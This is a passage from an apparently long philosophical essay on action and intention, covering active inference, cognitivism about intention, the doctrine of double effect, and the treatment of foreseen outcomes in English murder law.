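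The main rival explanation is causal. If we believe that one event caused another, we have reason to think that they happened close together, and we may adjust our uncertain impressions of their timing to match. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites a body of research that supports this view, including work by Marc Buehner. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* goes further and criticises the methods of the early studies. In more recent experiments, binding without an intended action was comparable to binding with one, and any difference intention made was small.

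If the causal explanation is right, binding is still connected with agency, since our own actions are among the causes we know best. But a measure of agency should distinguish "I did that" from "that made this happen". Binding does not reliably do so, and a change in binding does not by itself show a change in how much control people feel. Even that feeling would not prove that Jones acted intentionally, since he might feel that he had knocked over someone's coffee without having meant to.

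### Predictions in place of commands

In the accounts so far, a command moves the arm and a prediction checks the result. Active inference, a theory developed by Karl Friston and others, does without a separate command. It assumes that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its prediction errors. *Predictions not commands* describes two ways to do this. In perception, the brain revises its prediction to fit the input, and in action, it changes the input to fit the prediction.

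Suppose the brain predicts how a raised arm would feel through proprioception, the sense of where our limbs are, while the arm is still hanging down. *The Anatomy of Inference* explains that the brain could resolve the discrepancy by updating its expectation or by using the error to drive a movement that makes the prediction true. The movement relies on reflexes in the spinal cord. The prediction sets their target, much as a thermostat setting does for the heating, and the muscles contract until the arm feels as predicted. In *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, the process begins with a belief that we will make the movement.

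Which option wins depends on how much weight the brain gives to the expectation and how much to the senses. A simplified example with one joint shows how this works. The brain expects the arm to be at 30 degrees, the senses report 0, and x is the brain's estimate of where the arm is. If the expectation has a weight of 4 and the senses a weight of 1, the total error to reduce is:

F = ½ × 4 × (x − 30)² + ½ × 1 × (x − 0)²

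The estimate that makes F smallest is the weighted average:

x = (4 × 30 + 1 × 0) / (4 + 1) = 24 degrees

The brain now estimates 24 degrees, while the sensory signal is still 0. The remaining 24-degree error drives the reflexes, and the arm rises. If we reverse the weights, the estimate is (1 × 30 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 6 degrees. This estimate is close to the arm's lowered position, so the remaining error is only 6 degrees and the arm hardly moves.

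The movement depends on whether the brain keeps its expectation. If the brain goes on expecting 30 degrees and recalculates each time the arm reaches the estimate, the strong expectation takes the arm to 24, 28.8 and then 29.76 degrees. With the weights reversed, the arm approaches 30 degrees more slowly, reaching 6, 10.8 and then 14.64 degrees. If, in this second case, the brain instead adopts 6 degrees as its new expectation before the arm has moved, the next estimate is 1.2 degrees, and the movement dies out.

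The example assumes that the reflexes respond to the gap in degrees. If they responded to the gap multiplied by the weight on the senses, the drive to move would start the same in both cases, because 1 × 24 equals 4 × 6. The theory therefore has to explain how the reflexes can stay strong enough to lift the arm when the brain gives little weight to the evidence that the arm is down. Its proponents hold that the brain temporarily reduces the weight on sensory evidence when we move. They use this to explain why we can't tickle ourselves, which the forward-model account attributes to a successful prediction of the touch.

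Proponents claim that one advantage of active inference is that the brain no longer has to work out detailed instructions for the muscles. Countless combinations of muscle contractions would bring Jones's hand to the handle of the bag, and it is hard to see how the brain could calculate a suitable one from the handle's position alone. In active inference, the brain only has to predict how the arm will feel, and reflexes produce the contractions that fulfill the prediction. But *Embodied skillful performance* objects that this only appears to solve the hardest part of the problem. The brain still has to get from the handle's position to the right set of predicted sensations, and many different postures would put the hand on the handle.

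The theory is much like James's principle, but James's sleeper only has to think of getting up, whereas on this theory his brain must in some sense believe that he is getting up. These "beliefs" are probabilities encoded in the brain's state. As *Cultivating creativity* notes, they need not correspond to anything a person could put into words. Jones's brain can estimate that his arm is at 24 degrees without Jones thinking so.

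### The dark room

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, objects that if action serves to reduce surprise, the best way to avoid surprises would be to stay in a dark room, where hardly anything unexpected happens. But animals that did this would soon starve.

The standard reply is that "surprise" has a technical meaning. A sensation is surprising to the degree that it is improbable under the creature's own model of the world:

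surprise = −log p(sensation | model)

Humans have a model of the world, formed partly by evolution and partly by experience, in which they are usually fed, warm and among other people. The sensations in a dark room may be monotonous, but hunger and isolation are improbable under this model, so the longer someone stays, the more surprising their situation becomes. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats the dark-room problem as a misunderstanding because most agents would be very surprised to find themselves shut in a dark room.

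This reply explains why people leave a dark room, but not why they explore places they have never seen. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats that as a separate question. In later versions of the theory, agents explore because they choose plans partly by how much they expect to learn. Such an agent might well look for the light switch first, because seeing the room would show it where everything is.

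The reply is sound but limited, because it makes the theory depend on what we put into the model. If Jones seeks company, we can say that his model makes company probable, and if a hermit avoids it, we can say that his model makes it improbable. We learn something from this only if we can find out what a creature's model contains without inferring it from the creature's behavior. It is also strange to say that a starving man is surprised to be hungry, since he may have predicted his hunger for days and still want food.

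### Believing and wanting

This points to a deeper objection, that a theory that explains behaviour by predictions alone appears to lose the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires. Jones expects to be late for work but doesn't want to be. If expectations bring about their own fulfilment, it seems that the more certain he is of being late, the more he should dawdle.

A defender can reply that only some predictions reach the reflexes. Being late is not a sensation in the muscles, so no reflex can bring it about. This answers the Jones example, but we also predict movements of our own bodies that we would prefer not to happen. Someone with a tremor knows how their hand will shake when they lift a cup, and they try to hold the hand still.

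Wanting something could be explained as having a prediction that does not give way to evidence, but resistance to evidence seems to be the wrong way to tell wanting from believing. On this account, a thirsty man's brain goes on predicting that he has enough water, however dry his mouth is, until he drinks. In the example of the arm, an expectation with a high weight acts like an intention, and one with a low weight acts like an ordinary belief that the senses can correct. Wanting and believing would then differ in how they respond to error. But a man can go on believing that he is unlucky despite all the evidence and do nothing to make it true. And a gambler can badly want to win while knowing that he almost certainly won't, so how much he wants to win and how likely he thinks it is can vary independently.

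Recent versions handle the gambler with two sets of probabilities. One describes what the agent thinks would happen under each plan, and the other what it prefers. The agent chooses a plan whose likely results come close to its preferences. In these versions, Jones's forecast that he will be late belongs to the first set and his wish to be on time belongs to the second, so he has no reason to dawdle.

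This answers the charge that the theory erases the difference. But the second set of probabilities plays the role of desires, and is not a forecast even if it is called a set of "prior beliefs". The theory therefore loses part of its appeal, which was that it needed only one kind of state. It is left with a narrower claim about the last stage of action, that once Jones has settled on lifting the bag, a prediction of how his arm will feel may be what moves it. Some philosophers make a similar claim about the earlier stage, and hold that to settle on doing something is already to believe that one will do it.

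## Is intending to do something a way of expecting to do it?

"I am going to fail in this exam" can be a prediction or an expression of intention. Anscombe distinguished the two by whether the speaker would support the statement with evidence or with a reason for acting. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2004) imagines one student who expects to fail because he has failed every other exam in the course, and another who intends to fail because he wants to annoy his parents.

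The same fact can serve in either role. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler (2018) point out that both students might cite the difficulty of the exam, one because it makes failure likely and the other because failing such an unfair exam would prove a point. The difference lies in how the fact is supposed to support what each student says.

Anscombe held that an expression of intention is still about the future. If I say "I'm just going to get up" and then stay in bed, you can ask me why I didn't get up, and it would be absurd for me to reply that I hadn't been talking about the future. She noted that such a statement can be false either because the speaker is lying about what he intends or because he does not do it.

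A student who sincerely says that he is going to fail on purpose seems to commit himself to the claim that he will fail. According to cognitivism about intention, he believes this claim, because intending to do something is, or includes, believing that one will do it.

### Knowing what one is doing

Cognitivists often start from another of Anscombe's ideas, which she called knowledge without observation. If Jones is carrying his aunt's bag to a taxi and someone asks what he is doing, he can answer without watching himself. Her simplest example was the position of our limbs. I usually know that my knee is bent, but I don't know it by noticing a tingle.

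Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, traces the example to Wittgenstein, who moved his finger slightly, felt almost nothing, and could still describe the movement exactly. Anscombe counted this as knowledge because a person can be wrong about where a limb is. She did not count being able to say where it hurts as knowledge in the same sense.

It is harder to see how anyone could know about an action in this way. Opening a window involves the window as well as the arm, and the window may be stuck. Anscombe accepted that we often rely partly on observation, but thought our knowledge of what we are doing goes beyond what observation supports. She also rejected the solution that I am really doing whatever I think I am doing.

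Her model of practical knowledge was a man who directs a project, such as building a house, without seeing it. If the builders follow his orders, he knows what they are doing because he has decided it. If they put a door in the wrong place, the mistake is in the performance and not in his judgement, as with the shopping list, provided that he wasn't wrong about what was possible or how to achieve it. She asked how he could have knowledge at all in such a case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether she thought there could be practical knowledge of something that does not happen. The safer view is that he has practical knowledge only when things go as he ordered.

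Speaks doubts that this kind of knowledge can define intentional action. Someone who falls over because he is dizzy may know without observation that he is falling and why, but he isn't falling on purpose. And when I know without looking that I am walking to the fridge, my intention seems to explain my knowledge. Cognitivists have an account of how it could, since they hold that anyone who intends to do something already has a belief about it, and that in good conditions this belief amounts to knowledge.

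### The case for cognitivism

In *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971), Paul Grice imagines a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. When a friend says he will enjoy it, the man replies that he may not be there, because the police want to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by evening. The friend is baffled and tells him he should have said he intended to go if he could.

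"I will go, but I may not" sounds even stranger. It resembles G. E. Moore's famous sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves of Moore's sentence could be true, but the speaker seems to take back in the second half what he expressed in the first. If intending to go includes believing that one will go, we can explain why "I will go, but I may not" sounds strange in the same way.

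Gilbert Harman argued in 1976 that this belief is what distinguishes intentions from hopes and wishes. Jones can hope to win a lottery while thinking that he won't, but on Harman's view he cannot intend to meet his aunt without believing that he will meet her. Harman and others also used the belief to explain why our plans have to be consistent. Suppose that Jones intends to meet his aunt at nine and intends to be at his desk at nine, although he knows that he can't do both. There would be nothing irrational about wanting both, but there is something wrong with intending both. If intending includes believing, he has three beliefs:

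1. I will meet my aunt at nine.
2. I will be at my desk at nine.
3. I will not do both.

These cannot all be true, so the ordinary demand for consistent beliefs is enough to rule out his plans.

Kieran Setiya has given a similar explanation of why people who intend an end should also intend the necessary means. If Jones believes that he will meet his aunt, and that he will do so only if he sets off now, he ought to believe that he will set off now. Michael Bratman objects that this explains why Jones should believe that he will set off now, but not why he should intend to. Setiya therefore considers only means that Jones believes he will take because he now intends to take them. But Jones could presumably be wrong about having that intention.

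Bratman's own explanation of these demands is that plans allow us to coordinate what we do today with what we do tomorrow and with what other people do. Jones's two plans for nine o'clock would conflict whatever he believed about his chances of carrying them out.

### What kind of belief?

A student can believe that he will fail without intending to fail, so cognitivists have to explain what makes a belief an intention. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), David Velleman described intentions as "self-fulfilling expectations". A person has such an expectation because he wants it to come true, and the expectation represents him as having it for that reason.

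To explain how an expectation could bring about an action, Velleman proposed that people want to understand what they are doing. If Jones expects to walk to the station, he will understand what he is doing when he walks there, but he would be puzzled to find himself sitting in the park. This gives him a motive to do what he expects. In later work Velleman replaced the desire for self-knowledge with an aim that works below the level of the person's own thoughts.

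Bratman called his objection "the problem of promiscuity". If people have a general tendency to do what they expect themselves to do, then someone who expects to trip over a step or mispronounce a word should feel drawn to do so. Velleman's definition does not count these expectations as intentions, because they don't come from a desire for them to come true. But the tendency he describes should still move the person to fulfill them. Active inference faced the same difficulty when it seemed to imply that Jones should dawdle because he expects to be late.

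Setiya's work and Harman's later work avoid assuming such a general tendency by limiting the claim to certain beliefs. On their view, an intention is a belief about what one is doing or will do that can itself guide and motivate action through practical thought. This excludes the belief that one will trip, but it doesn't explain why only some beliefs can guide and motivate action.

Marušić and Schwenkler hold that to intend to do something is simply to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. On their view, the two students who say they will fail have the same belief, but one bases it on evidence, while the other, who intends to fail, bases it on what makes failing seem worthwhile.

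Marušić and Schwenkler argue that a belief can rest on something other than evidence, even though a belief is supposed to be true. They use Velleman's distinction between accepting a statement to reflect a truth that does not depend on us and accepting it to create a truth. In their example, a friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding because she wants to share a hotel room. Daniel has to form a belief about the future, but he does this by considering whether he would enjoy the wedding, what the journey would cost and whether he owes it to the couple, rather than by looking up how many weddings he has attended. If his intention to go is a belief that he will go, then deciding whether to go also answers his friend's question.

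Marušić and Schwenkler present this as the simplest explanation of how people like Daniel think, and admit there are others. Hauthaler (2023), in *Strong cognitivist weaknesses*, argues that their account is simple and elegant but fails to explain several features of intentions and of how we express them. Most of the debate, though, has been about cases where people seem to intend to do something they do not believe they will do.

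### Ten carbon copies

Donald Davidson described a man who writes on the top sheet of a stack with carbon paper between the pages, pressing hard to make ten copies at once. He doubts that the marks are reaching the last sheet. If all ten copies are legible, he seems to have made them intentionally, although he did not believe he was making ten copies and knew only that he was trying to.

Harman and Velleman reply to cases like this by saying that the person intends only to try. The copier believes he is trying, so his intention and his belief match. But if only six sheets are legible, he has still tried to make ten copies, yet it would be odd for him to say he has done everything he intended.

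A different reply relies on the fact that people can be doing something they never finish, as when someone is crossing the road and a car hits him. Michael Thompson has suggested that the copier knows he is making ten copies in this sense, even if he isn't sure they will all come out the first time. This reply works well if the copier can check the stack and go over the faint parts again. It is less convincing if he has only one attempt, as he might when signing a form that the clerk will take away at once.

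Setiya proposes a weaker principle, that anyone who acts intentionally does something in the belief that he is doing it. The copier believes that he is pressing on the paper, so the principle holds in his case. Speaks accepts it but notes that it is not enough to determine which actions are intentional. The person who turned on the light and alerted the burglar believed that he was turning on the light, but he did not alert the burglar intentionally. The principle also allows that the copier intends to make ten copies without believing that he will.

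Marušić and Schwenkler instead argue that such intentions are conditional. In their example, Isaac, a good but imperfect basketball shooter, intends to make a free throw provided that he does not shoot it wrongly, and he believes that he will make it on the same condition. Similarly, the copier could believe that he will make ten copies provided that he presses hard enough. But such a belief is nearly trivial, since even a hopeless shooter could believe that he will make the shot if he doesn't shoot it wrongly. Whyte's theory of belief had a similar problem when he added a belief that nothing would get in the way.

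### The forgetful cyclist

In Bratman's best-known example, he intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to go into autopilot and ride straight home. He therefore doesn't believe that he will stop.

In this case it does not help to say that the cyclist intends only to try to stop. Richard Holton remarked that nothing is keeping the cyclist out of the bookshop. He will have no trouble stopping if he remembers to, and if he forgets, he won't try.

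Marušić and Schwenkler distinguish two ways in which an intention can be partial. One person intends to go to a party but may decide to stay at home and watch films. Her intention is weak because she hasn't quite made up her mind. The cyclist has made up his mind, so they treat his intention as conditional on his attention not lapsing. He believes that he will stop unless it lapses. This is more informative than the copier's conditional belief, because a cyclist with no intention of stopping might remember the bookshop and still ride past it. But believing that he will stop if he remembers is not the same as believing that he will stop, and when he sets off he seems to intend simply to stop.

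Another reply, suggested by Setiya, is that forming an intention makes us more confident that we will act than we would otherwise be. Before deciding to stop, the cyclist may have thought there was a 5 per cent chance that he would, and now he thinks there is a 40 per cent chance. This seems true of him, but it weakens the case for cognitivism because, as Levy (2018) points out in *Why Cognitivism?*, the view's explanations of rational planning depend on outright belief.

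We can see why by returning to the demand for consistency. Suppose the cyclist intends to stop at the bookshop and also intends to stop at the grocer's, although he has time for only one. He might be 40 per cent confident of each:

P(bookshop) = 0.4, P(grocer's) = 0.4, P(both) = 0

P(at least one) = 0.4 + 0.4 − 0 = 0.8

These degrees of confidence are consistent, since they leave a 20 per cent chance that he will stop at neither. If his intentions are still at fault, the fault must lie outside his beliefs.

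Anscombe had already described a more extreme case, in which a man is determined not to break down under torture but is as certain as he can be that he will. He might say "I am not going to talk" to express his intention and "I am going to talk" to express his belief. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that anyone who thinks he may later choose to give up has only a weak intention. This seems wrong about a man who is as resolute as anybody could be and expects to talk only because he knows what torture does to people.

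### Do we need the belief?

Levy argues that the usual reasons for accepting cognitivism are too weak, so we should suspend judgement. These cases are open to interpretation, and he does not claim that they refute cognitivism.

One of those reasons is that "I am going to do it" can express either an intention or a belief. Levy replies that the same words can express other attitudes too. A student who hasn't studied may say "I'm going to pass" to keep his spirits up, and a child may say "I'm going to be prime minister." We don't conclude that either believes it. Perhaps "I am going to get up" expresses an intention somewhat as a groan expresses pain, without asserting anything.

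That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the fact that we can ask why the speaker didn't get up after all. But Davidson had suggested, more cautiously, that saying "I will do it", rather than intending to do it, may be what implies belief. If I tell you flatly that I will be at the concert, I invite you to rely on it, and doing this while privately doubting it would be misleading. Levy supports this explanation by comparing speech with thought. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" would be absurd even as a private thought. The cyclist would sound odd if he said "I'm going to stop at the bookshop, but I don't believe that I will", but his state of mind doesn't seem absurd. He can also avoid the oddity by saying "I intend to stop, but I may forget."

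Marušić and Schwenkler object that Davidson's view leaves it unclear how anyone could express an intention as opposed to a belief. The words "I intend to" seem to do this, but Marušić and Schwenkler reply that "I intend to go" is like "I believe it's raining", which we normally say when we are not quite sure. This is a good observation about usage, but it doesn't show that an unsure speaker's intention is incomplete, because he may be fully decided and unsure only about whether he will succeed.

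Cognitivists also argue that we could not plan around our intentions unless we believed we would carry them out. If Petra intends to be in Paris in February, she arranges to see friends there and not in New York. Levy answers that she can do so if she thinks there is a reasonable chance she will be there. If she is worried about an airline strike, she will book a hotel room she can cancel. Her friends can rely on her because she has told them she is coming.

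Levy last considers the argument that cognitivism explains practical knowledge. He doubts that such knowledge extends to the future. A person can be making bread while he reads a newspaper, because the dough is rising, and he can be walking home even while the path turns the other way. He is still doing these things if he takes a few wrong steps, so he can know fairly easily that he is doing them. Knowing that he will do something later takes much more. Someone on his way to the cafeteria may know that he will have soup, but someone who intends to visit a certain café the next time he is in Paris probably doesn't know that he will go, because he can easily forget or change his mind before then. People's knowledge of what they are doing now therefore can't support the belief that cognitivists attribute to him.

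### Believing without prior evidence

Grice had raised a different worry about the idea that a decision is a belief. When Jones decides to go to the station, he doesn't first collect enough evidence that he will go. If his decision is a belief, he has formed it because he wants it to be true, which Grice complained would be "licensed wishful thinking".

Velleman accepts that the belief comes before sufficient evidence for it, but argues that Jones is entitled to it anyway:

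1. Before he decides, Jones does not have enough evidence that he will go.
2. He knows that when he decides to do things of this kind, he does them.
3. He therefore knows that if he forms the belief by deciding to go, it will be true, and his decision will then give him evidence for it.

In ordinary wishful thinking, the second step is missing. Jones's aunt will not recover from a cold because he believes that she will.

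Rae Langton replied that this makes intention into a kind of faith. A man at the edge of a chasm might have no evidence that he can jump across it, but know that he would succeed if he believed he could. The belief meets Velleman's conditions, because it would be true once he had it. But it is doubtful that he could simply adopt it, or that it would be rational if he did. Setiya responds that we normally do need prior evidence, but that knowing how to do something can exempt us. Jones knows how to walk to the station, whereas the man at the chasm has no reason to think he knows how to jump that far.

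Marušić and Schwenkler also reject the comparison with faith. The man at the chasm wants to believe because the belief would help him. Jones's reasons, such as his aunt's heavy bags, are reasons for going to the station, and they would not support believing something regardless of whether he was going to do it. In *Intention as Belief* (2021), Schwenkler goes further, arguing that a strong belief of this kind also gives the person a real tendency to act as he intends, so Jones's belief is not a guess about something separate from it. But he can have a real tendency to go to the station and still not get there, so the belief that he will get there needs further support.

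Grice's explanation was that Jones infers what he will do from what he has decided and what he knows about his abilities. Sarah Paul has defended a similar view. The intention comes first, and the expectation is based on it as it might be based on any other evidence. Daniel can still decide whether to attend a wedding on the merits, without studying his own record, and then treat his decision as good evidence that he will be there. The cyclist reasons in the same way, but he knows that his own decisions of this sort are poor evidence of what he will do. Cognitivists need conditional beliefs or degrees of belief to explain his case, while Grice needs neither, which seems to me a modest advantage for Grice's view.

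### Where the two sides agree

Someone who rejects cognitivism can still hold that intentions are connected to expectations. Davidson held that we cannot intend what we believe to be impossible, and Bratman holds that rational intentions must be consistent with our beliefs. Levy lists several weak conditions that the copier and the cyclist would meet, including that people believe they might do what they intend, or at least do not believe that they can't. Requiring that people not believe they will fail is more controversial, because the man who expects to break down under torture may be a counterexample.

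Critics can also accept that a decision usually produces an expectation. Once Jones has decided to meet his aunt at the station, he and anyone he tells will normally expect him to be there. Critics disagree with cognitivists about whether Jones's expectation is the intention, a part of it, or a conclusion he draws from it.

Marušić and Schwenkler emphasise that bad news also affects intentions and predictions differently. If the porter learns that Jones often forgets appointments, he should become less confident that Jones will come. Jones can respond to the same information by keeping his intention and tying a knot in his handkerchief as a reminder. But if Jones learns that a flood has made the station unreachable, he can no longer intend to meet his aunt there, even if he still wishes he could.

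## Which of the outcomes an agent expects does it intend?

Once Jones has decided to meet his aunt, he expects to meet her, but he also expects to pass the post office, wear a little off the soles of his shoes and be late for work. He is surer of these other things than of the meeting, because his aunt may have missed her train. So we can't tell from how strongly he expects an outcome whether he intends it. Even if cognitivists are right that intending something includes expecting it, he doesn't intend most of what he expects.

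Whether an agent intends an outcome or only expects it matters more when the outcome is a death than when it is trivial. According to the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. Anyone who accepts the doctrine needs a way to tell which harms an agent intends.

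### Direct and oblique intention

Jeremy Bentham distinguished between directly and obliquely intentional consequences in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A consequence is directly intentional if the prospect of producing it helped cause the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person saw that it was likely, but the prospect of it did not help cause them to act.

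Bentham's example was the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought the king was in danger, the killing was unintentional. If he aimed at the stag, saw that he was just as likely to hit the king and shot anyway, the killing was obliquely intentional. If he shot the king in order to rob the body, it was directly intentional, though only as a means. If he killed the king purely out of hatred, the king's death was his ultimate end.

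In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick proposed that for exact moral or legal discussion "intention" should cover every consequence that the agent foresees as certain or probable. He imagined a revolutionary who blows up a train to kill the emperor on board. The revolutionary may have no wish to kill the other passengers, but Sidgwick thought it absurd to say that he did not intend to kill them. He argued that nobody can escape responsibility for a bad consequence they foresaw by pleading that they did not want it.

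Anscombe attacked Sidgwick's view in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She described a man with a duty to support a child, who has to choose between doing something disgraceful and going to prison, where he can't support anyone. On Sidgwick's view, if he chooses prison, he is as responsible for ceasing to support the child as he would be if he had stopped because he was tired of paying.

Sidgwick was right that we are responsible for the outcomes we foresee, but this doesn't show that we intend them all, because people can be responsible for more than they intend. For example, we blame people for harm they carelessly failed to foresee, and nobody thinks they intended it.

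Bentham's narrower test faces a different problem. Frances Kamm imagines someone who wants to give a party for fun, but not if she has to clean up alone. She expects her guests to feel indebted to her and help, so she goes ahead. The prospect of their feeling indebted helped lead her to give the party, but she does not give it in order to make them feel indebted.

### Two bombers

Bratman looked for the difference between intended and merely expected outcomes in what an intention does once formed. Many philosophers now think that intentions cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs, because intentions have their own role in reasoning, planning and guiding action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy especially cites his *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) for this view.

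In that book, Bratman compares two bombers who both want to help their country win a war. The terror bomber plans to attack a school, so that the children's deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. The strategic bomber plans to attack a munitions factory, and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. The two bombers are equally certain that children will die.

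An agent who intends an outcome has to work out how to bring it about. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, including when they will be in class and what kind of bomb to use. The strategic bomber has to work out how to destroy the factory. He knows that bombing it will kill the children, but he does not have to work out how to kill them.

An intention also rules out plans incompatible with it. Suppose each bomber is considering a troop movement that has some military advantage but would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. The terror bomber has to reject the movement because it would wreck his plan. The strategic bomber can order it, and will presumably be glad that the school is empty.

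Finally, an intention guides further effort. If the terror bomber learns mid-flight that the children have moved to another school, he will change course and go after them, whereas the strategic bomber will fly on to the factory.

By any of these tests, Jones does not intend to be late. He isn't looking for ways to be late, he would accept a lift that got him to work on time, and he won't slow down if he finds he is early. By the same tests, the host in Kamm's party example does not intend her guests to feel indebted. She isn't looking for ways to make them feel that way, and if they offered to help out of kindness instead, she would do nothing to make them feel indebted.

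Bratman considered an argument that the strategic bomber does intend the deaths. The bomber seriously weighed them against the military gain and decided to go ahead. He therefore seems to have chosen the whole package, deaths included, and people normally intend what they choose. Bratman replied that someone can weigh up a whole package and still intend only part of it. The bomber took the deaths into account when deciding, but afterwards he solves problems, rules out conflicting plans and guides his flying only in order to destroy the factory.

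The tests do not measure how bad a person is. A strategic bomber who hated the children and was delighted that they would die would still not intend their deaths, as long as he would do nothing to ensure them.

### Only seeming dead

Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber needs only that the enemy believe, until the war is over, that the children are dead. If the children came back to life after that, his plan would still have worked. He can therefore claim that he intends only that they seem dead, and that their deaths are a side effect.

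Philippa Foot had already raised this problem, now called the problem of closeness, in 1967. She imagined explorers trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in the entrance, and they could use dynamite to blow him out. It would be ludicrous for them to say that they intended only to blow him to pieces and merely foresaw that he would die. If such excuses were acceptable, hardly anyone would count as intending to harm anyone. Foot suggested that blowing the man up and killing him are too close together for the explorers to intend only the first.

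Closeness can't simply mean near-certainty. If it did, the strategic bomber would intend the deaths of the children beside the factory, since they are as certain to die as the terror bomber's victims. The distinction between intending and foreseeing was supposed to show that the strategic bomber does not intend those deaths.

One reply is that Bennett's bomber still has to work out how to achieve his end. He presumably reasons that the enemy will surrender if they think the children are dead, and that he can make them think so by killing the children. Killing them is then his means, and Bratman's tests apply to it as they would to any other means. He chooses a time when the children are in class and a bomb powerful enough to kill them. It doesn't matter that he would have used a harmless method if he had one. A burglar who breaks a window intends to break it, even if he would rather have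 had a key. The bomber also can't change his plan by describing it differently to himself. In *Intention*, Anscombe dismissed as "obvious bosh" the idea that people can determine their intentions by making a little speech to themselves.

This reply works less well in the explorers' case, because their plan need not include killing. They only have to think that if they light the fuse, the man will no longer be in the hole. William FitzPatrick therefore distinguishes what an action causes from what it consists in. An explosion at the factory causes deaths next door, but the man's death consists in his being blown to pieces and is not a separate event that this causes. FitzPatrick holds that the explorers can't intend to blow the man to pieces and merely foresee his death.

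That may be the right moral verdict, but it is doubtful as an account of what they intend. Jones can meet his aunt on purpose, knowing that she is the richest woman in the county, without aiming to meet the richest woman in the county. An agent can know that two descriptions fit the same event when only one of them describes the agent's aim.

Some defenders of double effect accept that intentions are this narrow. John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle argued in 2001 that a surgeon who crushes a baby's skull to save the mother in an obstructed labour may intend only to make the head smaller, with the baby's death as a side effect. If the operation is wrong, they think, it must be because accepting that side effect is unjust.

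Warren Quinn instead asked whether the agent intends to involve the victims in something that will serve his purpose because it involves them. The terror bomber needs the children, whether dead or only apparently dead, whereas the strategic bomber would do just as well if the school were empty. The explorers need to do something to the man in the entrance, so Quinn's test groups them with the terror bomber. The test separates the cases neatly and may be all that double effect requires, but it leaves open whether anyone intended a death.

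### Near-certainty in English law

Criminal courts have to decide which expected outcomes a defendant intended. In England and Wales, someone who unlawfully kills a person is guilty of murder only if they intended to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm. The Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) notes that no statute defines intention for this purpose, so judges have had to explain it.

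English courts took a long time to settle how much foresight is enough. In a 1960 case, a man had driven off with a policeman clinging to his car. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, treated him as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed this rule in 1967. In 1974 the Lords considered a woman who had burned down her rival's house and killed the rival's children. Three of the five judges upheld her murder conviction, but one required her to have foreseen death or serious injury as highly probable, another as probable, and the third only as a serious risk.

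In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords considered the case of a man who had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to kill or seriously injure his son. The trial judge told the jury it could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and it did. The Lords held that this instruction blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

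They approved a direction from a case of 1986, *Nedrick*, with one change. In the version that the House of Lords adopted, jurors are not entitled to find the necessary intention unless they are sure of two things:

1. Death or serious bodily harm was a virtual certainty as a result of what the defendant did, barring some unforeseen intervention.
2. The defendant appreciated this.

The original used "infer" instead of "find". Lord Steyn, who gave the leading speech, accepted that such a strict test has a drawback. If a terrorist's bomb kills the person sent to defuse it, the terrorist may be guilty only of manslaughter, because he probably did not foresee that death as virtually certain.

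Jurors need the test only if the defendant was not aiming at the result. Oxford University Press's *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, written for law students, discusses a man who acts in order to kill a woman but thinks his plan is unlikely to succeed. He still intends to kill her. The law thus allows, as cognitivism's critics do, that people can intend what they do not expect.

Lawyers still disagree about whether foreseeing a result as virtually certain is itself intending it, or only evidence from which a jury may infer intention. Lord Steyn took the first view when he wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". But the direction only forbids jurors to find intention when either condition is unmet, and does not require them to find it when both are met.

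In *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the defendants had thrown a young man from a bridge into a river, and the Court of Appeal followed the wording of the *Woollin* direction. According to a summary from the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the court held that *Woollin* had not yet laid down a substantive rule of law and that the trial judge had gone too far in treating it as one. The court still upheld the convictions, and remarked that there was very little difference between a rule of evidence and a rule of law once virtual certainty was required.

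The choice had mattered more in 2000, when surgeons wanted to separate conjoined twins to save one, knowing that the operation would kill the other. Two of the three appeal judges thought that, after *Woollin*, the surgeons would in law intend the weaker twin's death, so they relied on a defence of necessity to permit the operation. The third thought the surgeons would not intend the death, because it was not their purpose.

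It is hard to see what the foresight could be evidence of. Suppose a man puts a bomb on an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo. We know why he did it, and his certainty that the crew will die does not suggest that he secretly wanted them to. By Bratman's tests he does not intend their deaths, since he would make no further effort to kill them if they all parachuted to safety. A jury that finds he intended to kill them is applying a wider sense of the word, like Sidgwick's but limited to what is virtually certain, rather than uncovering a hidden aim. The Law Commission similarly describes the law as allowing a jury to find intention even when the defendant did not intend the result in the ordinary sense of the word.

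Since the jury can do this but does not have to, it can convict the insurance bomber and acquit a surgeon, even though both were certain that someone would die. The criminal lawyer Jeremy Horder has called this freedom "moral elbow-room". It may produce the right verdicts, but it lets a finding of intention depend on what the jury thinks of the defendant's reasons.

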